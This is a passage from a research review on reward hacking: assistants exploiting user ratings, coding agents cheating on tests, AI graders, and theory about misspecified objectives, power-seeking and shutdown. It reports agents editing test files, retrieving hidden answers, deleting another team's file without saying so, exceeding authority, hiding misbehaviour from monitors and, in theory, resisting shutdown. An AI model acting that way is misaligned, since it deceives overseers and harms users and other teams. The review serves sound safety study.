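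The researchers decided how the susceptible simulated users would rate the assistant, so the results show how training on such ratings changes the assistant, but not how many real people would give them. Some settings were also artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The booking tool always failed, and users who made the risky choice always enjoyed it. *CogManip* (2026), a manipulation benchmark that also relies on simulated users, warns that such users may lack real people's emotional swings and resistance.

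The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit weaknesses users already have, but it barely tests the slow change in users' standards that Carroll and colleagues' theory describes. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user.

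### What companies optimise

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a reward model to the heart emoji that real users attached to Meta AI's replies. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They then trained three versions of the assistant, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on this reward, and compared them on live traffic.

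The highest weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the score from a separate helpfulness model by 16%. Replies became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so a small and probably unusual set of reactions shaped the reward for everyone.

The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. An assistant that keeps ending conversations is unlikely to be making users dependent on it. Optimising a model for a signal that correlated with retention in past data can therefore produce quite different behaviour.

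A second Meta project openly pursued engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the development of AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users did with them. Neither measure would distinguish someone enjoying a hobby from someone who can't stop.

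Training scored one reply at a time, mostly by how engaging trained annotators found it, so it did not directly reward changing users over time. But Meta also switched to a different training algorithm because it produced more engagement in live tests. A week-long test can favour a model whose effect on people builds up over several days, even if no training step accounts for effects that far ahead. Choosing among a few candidates is much weaker optimisation than training, but the choice is repeated with every version.

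Memory across conversations, which ChatGPT already had in 2024, makes both targeting and gradual influence easier. It can supply the cues that identify a susceptible user, as a simulated memory file did in Williams and colleagues' main experiment, and it lets an assistant continue influencing a user from one conversation to the next. Memory alone doesn't create an incentive to do either, because training still has to reward the result.

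### Evidence on beliefs, attachment and dependence

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and academic co-authors, is the largest study of influence in ordinary use. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which users returned for more and built on each confirmation. These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.048% would be 48,000 conversations.

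Potentially harmful conversations were more common when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users treated Claude as a partner or a substitute for a therapist, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first.

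Users' ratings did little to discourage this. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that conflicted with their values, and many of these users expressed regret. Users therefore seem to penalise influence mainly when they notice it. The study can't show that the distortion itself caused the higher ratings, because it has no ratings of alternative replies to the same people.

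The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether it rose because the models changed, the users changed, or different users chose to leave ratings.

Findings on companionship are mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The study is observational, and nearly two-thirds of participants dropped out, so people who were already withdrawing from others may account for part of the result. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a longitudinal experiment that likewise linked heavier chatbot use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less socialising.

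Other studies found benefits. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a chatbot helped less than texting with another person, although the people who texted each other had met briefly beforehand. A minority of users may also fare badly without this showing in the average effect. *CoMPASS* (2026) summarises research that found a subgroup whose emotional dependence grew.

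According to *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), emotional conversations appear to be concentrated among the more engaged users. If a company trains on reactions from all its conversations, these users will each supply more data than other users, on average, and so could have more influence on training.

### How to tell whether training rewards influence

An assistant can change people even if its training doesn't favour doing so. An accurate answer can change someone's beliefs, and a lonely person may grow attached to any patient listener. Training selects for influence only if replies that change users become more common because the changed users give better ratings. Rewarding flattery that people already enjoy, as in the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, is a different problem, because flattery can earn better ratings without changing anyone's standards.

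The companion studies measure how these products affect their users, and the Meta papers show how training on people's reactions affects models. But no study described here shows that a product's training made a lasting change in users more common because that change earned higher reward. A developer could test this with data that outsiders don't have.

To test whether an assistant changes its users' preferences, a developer could randomly assign people to different versions for several months, then ask them and a group of newcomers to rate the same replies without knowing which version wrote them. In the essay example, the student would now give praise a 9 and a newcomer would give it a 4. Random assignment matters because long-standing users may rate praise higher only because people who like praise are the ones who stay.

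A gap like this would show that the assistant had changed its users' standards, but not that training had selected for this effect. To test for selection, the developer would train several copies of the assistant with different weights on user feedback and different horizons. If the gap appears even at zero weight, it is at least partly a side effect. If it widens as the weight or the horizon increases, the feedback loop probably rewards influencing users' standards. The developer could then train on newcomers' ratings instead of long-standing users' ratings and see whether the gap shrinks.

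Developers need a separate test for whether a model targets vulnerable users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) uses pairs of messages that differ only in what the customer discloses, such as having nobody to talk to or having family and friends. Running such pairs on a model before and after training on user feedback would show whether it had learned to treat vulnerable people differently. Developers would also have to report results for small groups, because a rise in harmful replies from zero to 50% among 2% of users raises the overall rate by only one percentage point.

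Meta's comparison of three weights on live traffic had much of the design needed to test whether an assistant can earn better ratings by changing its users. It would have needed to follow the same people for months and measure their loneliness, their reliance on the assistant and their standards, as well as how many hearts they gave.

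## Do the same failures appear when agents are rewarded for results?

Developers can avoid relying on raters' and users' reactions by rewarding an agent only for results, such as a program that passes its tests. But an agent that can run commands and edit files may find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

### How long are the tasks that agents complete alone?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about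 an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how METR estimates the time people need for tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Even 12 hours of work is far more than a rater could check in ten minutes.

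Progress has been slower on work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with automatic checks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

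### Which theorems still apply?

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat human ratings, AI judgements and verifiable rewards alike as ways of reducing a complicated goal to a simple score. Very different behaviours can therefore earn the same reward. For example, checking only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a lucky guess and a valid derivation the same mark.

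They call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of this loss of information, which is too strong. A coarse score does harm only if some of the behaviours it rewards are bad and training makes them more common. Many of the earlier theorems don't depend on where the score comes from, though, and these carry over to a pass/fail check:

| Result | Does it apply to a pass/fail check? |
|---|---|
| Imperfect proxies are almost always hackable in the strict sense | Yes, under the same conditions on the set of policies |
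| Low average error can hide high regret | Yes, if wrongly passed attempts are rare in the test data |
| Optimisation amplifies any feature that varies with the reward | Yes |
| Enormous scores can raise average reward at almost no KL cost | No, because the reward can't exceed 1 |
| Raters' bias towards agreement enters the reward | No, unless a person or AI model does the grading |
| Fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count | No, because there are no votes to combine |
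| Hidden information leads to deceptive inflation or overjustification | The arithmetic holds for any score, but the interpretation assumes a rater with beliefs |

When agents are rewarded for results, a score from tests replaces the rater's estimate. An agent could fool the tests, or put effort into passing them instead of doing something more useful.

### Why hard tasks favour cheating

In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, if passing a check earns 1 and failing earns 0, training multiplies the odds of every passing attempt, relative to a failing one, by exp(1/β). If the check is flawed and dishonest attempts can pass, they get the same boost as honest ones. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so nearly all the trained policy's attempts pass.

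Suppose the base policy cheats on 1% of its attempts and cheating always works. The result then depends on how often honest attempts succeed:

| Honest attempts that pass | Cheating after training at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

Training barely changes the rate of cheating on easy tasks, because honest work earns the same reward. But on the hardest tasks, most successes come from cheating, so training mostly reinforces cheating.

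Greater capability can therefore raise or lower the rate. A better model solves more tasks honestly, which moves it up the table. It may also find more ways to cheat, and developers will probably give it harder tasks. The formula describes the theoretical optimum. Without a KL penalty, honest and dishonest policies that always pass earn the same reward, and which one training settles on depends on which attempts happen to be sampled.

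### An experiment with two scores

Researchers can rarely see both the proxy and the true reward for a commercial agent. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted small grid puzzles from 2017 that record both. In one puzzle, Boat Race, an agent should complete laps of a track but earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. In another, Absent Supervisor, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but its hidden score drops every time it takes the shortcut.

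They first tested four existing models without describing the goals or the rewards. GPT-5-mini often stepped back and forth across one arrow tile, while a reasoning version of Qwen3 completed laps. In a puzzle about accepting shutdown, the same Qwen model got a high hidden score because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect and walked into it.

The missing instructions explain part of these results. When Çağatan and Zhao told a non-reasoning version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22. This closed more than half the gap to the reasoning version's score of 48, though they emphasise the gap that remained.

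The training experiment is better evidence about rewards. They trained four older Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed score. Before training, all four scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between the two scores. The larger models ended up with roughly these scores:

| Puzzle and model | Observed score | Hidden score | Best possible hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
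| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | 22 | 0 | 50 |

Training opened a gap in both puzzles, and in Absent Supervisor the gap was about 15 points for both model sizes. But the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score was also much higher after training than before. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as requiring the trained policy to do worse than the base policy, so this result doesn't meet their definition.

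In Boat Race, by contrast, better optimisation of the same proxy would have led to the intended behaviour. Completing laps would have earned an observed score of about 50, more than twice what the models got by going back and forth. The training algorithm compared attempts in groups of four and reinforced the better ones, so it could reinforce laps only if an attempt included one. If a model completed a lap once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.4% of groups would contain an example.

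Çağatan and Zhao tried to make the models explore more by giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to question the obvious move, showing them more of their own history and rewarding randomness. None of these methods led the models to the safe policy in the puzzles where the researchers tried them, and a larger bonus for randomness made the output incoherent.

Training can fail even when the observed score measures exactly what the designers want. In a third puzzle, the smaller models learned to walk into water instead of looking for the goal, because drowning ended the episode quickly and avoided the small penalty for every extra step. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the goal, but others did not.

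These puzzles are much simpler than software work, and Çağatan and Zhao leave testing coding agents to future research. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can settle on a shortcut early, but weaker evidence that every proxy reward leads to one.

### How coding agents cheat

Coding agents have tampered with the tests and measurements that determine their scores. ICLR Blogposts' *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* collects examples from 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited a test file so that all the tests would pass. OpenAI's o3 retrieved answers that the scoring program had already calculated. o3 also switched off a step needed to time a program correctly, which made its solution appear almost infinitely fast.

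An agent can also leave the tests alone and write a program that returns the expected outputs without doing the calculation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour, together with tampering, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models could see some of the tests for each problem, and GPT-4 judged whether each solution gamed them:

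| Training | Solutions that gamed the tests | Success on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4% | 29–33% |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 55–61% | 34–39% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 42–48% | 32–36% |

Gaming increased about fifteenfold while real performance improved by 5 or 6 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the held-out tests would think the training had succeeded. The KL penalty reduced gaming by about a quarter, but it also removed between a third and two-thirds of the performance improvement.

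In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment that had no route to the answers, and nearly every model still tried to find them. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to inspect the version-control system's internal storage or search the file system for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as the calculation above would predict.

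Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but a model might also try unusual methods because the ordinary ones had failed. Human programmers often consult a project's history when they are stuck, which is cheating only if the task forbids it. To test Gui's explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model, one in environments with leaks and one in environments without them, and compare their searches.

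### Do newer agents cheat less?

The best current agents seldom cheat in at least one independent test, but cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 ordinary work scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, which suggests that Google has improved, although the two Gemini models may differ in ways other than age.

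Gray Swan counts harmful shortcuts as well as tampering. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A check that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks.

Even at a rate of 0.8% per task, the chance of at least one case of cheating across 100 independent tasks would be about 55%. The actual risk may be lower, because most everyday tasks probably provide less incentive to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

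Other tests show a less consistent trend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier model it tested on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. But AISI found that the model exceeded its authority in simulated security tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Anthropic's models do well in Gray Swan's comparison, but in Anthropic's own tests Claude Mythos 5.1 often used solutions left in its files without telling the user.

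The trend therefore depends on the developer, the kind of shortcut, and what evaluators can detect. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating. The same method may find fewer cases in models that solve hard problems without visible reasoning, even if those models cheat just as often.

### Can cheating on code lead to other misbehaviour?

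In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported evidence that a model that learns to game tests can learn to misbehave in other ways too. According to a summary of the study by Beigi and colleagues, a model that learns to exploit a proxy reward in one area can acquire more strategic misbehaviour, such as appearing compliant under monitoring but pursuing other aims when unobserved.

Beigi and colleagues found a milder kind of spread when they trained a model to game programming tests. Its sycophancy, which the training hadn't rewarded, was 22.5% higher and grew faster once the model had little left to gain from gaming the tests. However, they had also rewarded the model for evading a detector, so ordinary training on tests that can be gamed might have a smaller effect.

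Earlier work showed that narrow training can have broad effects even without a reward. According to ICLR Blogposts, Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code given to users without a warning. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. Later studies linked such changes to patterns of internal activity resembling a misaligned persona, which researchers could strengthen or suppress.

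One way to understand this is to view a model, as Wolf and colleagues do, as a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved components. Suppose the ill-behaved component has a weight of 1% and cheats half the time, while the rest of the model cheats 1% of the time. On a task that can only be passed by cheating, about 34% of the successful attempts come from the ill-behaved component. If training then gives that component more weight, its other behaviors become more common too.

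By the same arithmetic, the wording of the training task may also matter. If the instructions allowed the shortcut, the rest of the model might take it half the time as well. Both components would then be equally likely to succeed, and the ill-behaved component's share would stay at 1%. This is only an illustration, since training could change the rate of cheating without affecting anything else.

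Misbehaviour that grows out of reward hacking may survive later safety training, as it did in research that Wang and colleagues describe. One possible reason is that preference training on chat directly trains only behaviour in chat. The KL-penalised solution is separate for each prompt, so a model's answers to ordinary questions can improve while its conduct in a long coding session stays the same. That conduct would improve only if the chat training generalised to it, which a developer can't confirm by testing the model in chat.

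There is better evidence that misbehaviour can spread than that it usually does. Beigi and colleagues used small models, and Betley and colleagues chose training data that was harmful in itself. Commercial training mixes many tasks and rewards, some of which may counteract the effect.

### AI models as graders

Many results can't be checked automatically. For example, no unit test can establish whether a report is insightful or a research plan is worth pursuing, so developers may use an AI model to grade such work. Training then optimises for whatever that model scores highly, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, includes work that benefits from its blind spots.

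One known bias is a preference for AI work over human work. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Anthropic found only a slight bias when it checked for favouritism by changing the label on a transcript, whereas Epoch AI compared different pieces of work.

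A grader's preference for its own style may do less damage in training than it seems to. If the grader adds half a point to every answer in that style, and all the sampled answers are in it, the bonus cancels out and has no effect on training. The bonus matters when answers vary in style, or when a developer uses the grader to decide whether AI work is good enough to replace a person's.

Mistakes that the grader and the policy share are more serious because they don't cancel out. If both come from the same base model, they may accept the same faulty argument, and answers that use it will then score higher than answers that admit a difficulty. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that model graders are weakest on the kind of work that a program can't grade.

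A second model can watch for exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained an "auditor" to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal activity, while another model learned to evade it. They then used the auditor to adjust the reward:

adjusted reward = reward × (estimated probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the adjustment is. With γ = 1, an answer that scores 4 but has a 10% chance of being genuine gets 0.4, while one that scores 2 with a 90% chance gets 1.8. In the programming experiment, the adjustment reduced gaming from 55–61% to 16–22% and gave slightly better results on held-out tests than ordinary training. Gaming was still at least four times as common as before reinforcement learning.

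The formula also has a weakness when rewards are negative, because it favors answers that are less likely to be genuine. An answer with a reward of −2 and a 10% chance of being genuine gets −0.2, which is better than the −1.8 for an equally bad answer with a 90% chance. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a learned reward, so a developer would need to choose one that keeps the rewards positive.

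### Removing the weakness or moving it

Verifiable rewards remove some of RLHF's problems. The result of a unit test doesn't depend on a rater's opinions or fatigue, or on how confidently the agent explains its work. A test's faults are also easier to study than a rater's, because a developer can read the test's code, run it again and repair it.

Repairs can greatly reduce cheating. In the earlier example, honest attempts passed a hard task 1% of the time and training raised cheating from 1% to 50%. To keep cheating below 5% after training, the developer would have to cut the base policy's rate of successful cheating to about 0.05%. It would help to keep the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach and to test the final program on cases the agent hasn't seen.

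Penalising every exploit that a monitor catches is riskier than removing opportunities to cheat. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, described in ICLR Blogposts, models responded to such penalties with subtler misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Removing an opportunity avoids this problem, but the developer has to find it first.

Most of the weakness therefore shifts to how the developer specifies the check. The developer has to anticipate what an agent might do over many hours, including side effects such as deleting another team's files, and make sure that the reward reflects them. This is feasible for a sorting program, but for a week of research it may be as hard as judging the research itself, and the developer will again need a person or an AI model to grade the work.

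## What does theory predict for far more capable agents?

An agent that works unsupervised for a week has many ways to score well, and the developer has to convey enough about what people want to rule out the bad ones. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower limit on how much information this takes. They conclude that developers could not realistically supply that much for a sufficiently capable agent, so giving such an agent a fixed objective would tend to end in catastrophe. This conclusion depends on the theorem's assumptions and on quantities that nobody has measured.

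The theory covers objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Marklund and colleagues count RLHF among these objectives by defining the outcome as the full record of what the agent observes. The theory does not cover objectives that score actions directly, for instance by how closely they match a person's.

### Acting blindly and pursuing the wrong goal

The theory measures true reward on a scale from −1 to 1 and compares an agent with two baselines. One, the "contemporary value", is the best average reward from a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

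The "primordial value" is the best average reward from an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. Marklund and colleagues expect its true reward to be close to zero, well below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between the primordial and contemporary values.

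In this theory, the danger comes from the agent's competence. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for keeping outages rare and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to manage either step.

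### Why a safe proxy needs so much information

The theorem gives the minimum information about true reward that a safe proxy must carry:

information ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL(Bern(threshold) ‖ Bern(primordial value))

Attainability is the chance that an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest attainability. Bern(p) is a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the KL divergence between the two coins is in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Strictly, the second coin's probability is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the underlying reward.

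Marklund and colleagues explain the proof with a toy case. In a version with round numbers, one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and each outcome, safe or not, has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. This is the same as giving every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000,000, then drawing one label and making only the outcomes with that label attainable.

The designer must choose the proxy before the draw. The agent then picks the attainable outcome that ranks highest under the proxy, so the proxy determines a million choices, one for each label. For the agent to be safe half the time, half of these choices must be safe, but an outcome picked at random is safe only once in 1,000. Raising the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 takes about 4 bits of information per label. Because the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated, information about one label doesn't help with another, so the total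 is about 4 million bits.

### Is that too much to supply?

Four million bits is half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. The requirement grows as safe or attainable outcomes become rarer, but at very different speeds. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Highest attainability | Primordial value | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001 | 0.5 megabytes |
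| One in a million | 10⁻¹² | 2.4 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.001 | 0.5 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.5 terabytes |

The requirement grows less than fivefold if safe outcomes become a billion times rarer, but a thousandfold if outcomes become a thousand times less attainable.

Collecting half a megabyte through comparisons alone would take at least 4 million of them, because each choice between two answers conveys at most one bit. But a reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. It also has room to store the information. With 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a reward model can hold about 1.1 trillion bits, so the formula would rule it out only if attainability were below about one in 280 billion.

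Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for the coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes as a contingency plan, because any particular one is unlikely to be attainable. However, the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits.

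This would take a terabyte only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. That is conceivable, since nearly every possible string of that length is gibberish. But a designer could exclude most of the gibberish with a short rule, such as requiring all readings to stay within their normal range. The theorem does not account for such rules because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated. The argument that the amount of information would be prohibitive therefore depends mostly on that assumption.

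### Do the assumptions hold?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups that share a reward. The formula is the same but uses the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this could be as low as the attainability of a single outcome, but this assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group held 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable one time in a million, the group would be attainable about one time in 1,000, and the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to about 4,000.

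A group as broad as "the grid runs as it did last year" is probably attainable in almost every environment, so the formula would require only about 4 bits. A 4-bit proxy could still be unsafe, because the theorem gives only the minimum number of bits needed, but the theorem would no longer show that a safe proxy is hard to specify.

The assumption of a fixed objective matters just as much. In the toy case, the factor of a million arises because the designer commits to a proxy before learning which outcomes are attainable. A designer who could wait until the attainable outcomes were drawn would need to name only one favourite, which takes 4 bits. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they can collect new comparisons as an agent reveals its options, provided they see the options before the agent acts on the wrong one.

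The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. Training usually stops before reaching that policy or penalises distance from a base policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that such limits can make even a crude proxy useful. Some proxy, optimised to some strength, beats the contemporary value however few bits the designer supplies, as long as the best blind policies have some chance of differing in true value.

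Suppose an agent can choose between two default policies, one worth 0.4 and the other 0.6, and the designer's hint about which is better is right 51% of the time. The hint carries only about 0.0003 bits, but following it earns 0.502 on average, compared with 0.5 without it. The theorem guarantees only a gain of this kind, which may be tiny, and doesn't establish how much optimisation is safe. It is consistent with the measured curves for learned rewards, where true reward rises before it falls.

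### A new definition of catastrophe

One weakness of the primordial value is that it depends on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) replaces both baselines. The "baseline value" is now what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The "orthogonal value" is what they would get from a course of events that is unrelated to their preferences and that a very short computer program could describe.

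Performance is then catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

value ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a player who has spent a long time building a city in the game Minecraft. A world of randomly chosen blocks has a very short description and contains no city, so falling to its value means losing everything the player built. That world is still much better than one designed to horrify the player. In a simpler grid world, they calculate a baseline value of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0, so performance below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. A robot that knocks over a vase is harmful but hardly catastrophic, because it does only slightly worse than no robot.

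This definition is easier to defend, but it doesn't predict what agents will do, and the March theorem still uses the old baselines. The definition also depends on average performance. In the grid world, an agent that doubled the baseline value nine times out of ten and destroyed everything the tenth time would average about 14, so its performance would not count as catastrophic to any degree.

### Values left out or weighed wrongly

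An older argument makes the danger easier to see. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an agent whose proxy omits something people value while every value competes for the same resources. Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero:

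| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The agent first improves the system by adding what it lacks, then ruins it by taking resources from whatever the proxy ignores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value can fall below any given level, regardless of which attributes the proxy omits or how the agent optimises it. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The loss in the table is mild because well-being cannot fall below zero.

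An agent may produce bad outcomes even if its objective includes every attribute people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that values the same two attributes as its owners, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but weighs them differently. It could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Even so, it would always end at a point where neither attribute could be improved without reducing the other.

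They also show that a very small error in a proxy can cause a disaster. Suppose an agent controls two railway switches, and one of the four settings makes two trains collide. If the proxy scores the other three settings correctly but gives the collision a perfect score, an agent that optimizes it will cause the collision. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single wrong score can still cause a collision. This is a stronger version of the finding that low average error doesn't guarantee low regret.

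These proofs show that disastrous proxies exist, but not how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues call one of their own constructions unnatural. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that the danger of an incomplete objective depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

Correcting the proxy can also remove the problem. In the table, favouring revenue and engagement is right at the start, when they are scarcest, but wrong once all four attributes are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can guarantee improvement by regularly updating the proxy to cover what matters most at the time, if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often the proxy is updated, and doesn't block the updates. An agent that works alone for 27 hours can go much further between corrections than one whose work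 a person checks every hour.

### Why an agent might keep its options open

An agent might block correction because shutdown ends its chances of earning reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the average reward an agent could achieve across many possible reward functions, so a state that leaves more options open generally gives more power. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

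Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle in one of three rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal in 99% of assignments. The agent doesn't need any desire to survive, because most assignments put the highest reward in one of the rooms.

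The word "most" gives every possible reward assignment equal weight, but developers don't assign rewards at random, and they can give shutdown the highest reward whenever a user asks for it. Turner and colleagues point this out, and state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The shutdown result applies to optimal policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, in a finite environment that the agent can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the analysis of power to policies that are nearly optimal. An assistant has much less reason to protect its future options when its training scores each chat answer separately than when it is trained on long tasks.

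Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for many goals, an agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that an agent would care too little about such things to hold back. The symmetry theorem doesn't show this, because it covers rewards regardless of which ones training would produce.

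### Can greater capability suddenly make behaviour worse?

The earlier figure of hacking in five of nine settings comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They wrote nine plausible but flawed rewards for a video game and for simulators of traffic, pandemic policy and diabetes treatment, then trained agents of different sizes on them. In five cases, true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a particular agent size.

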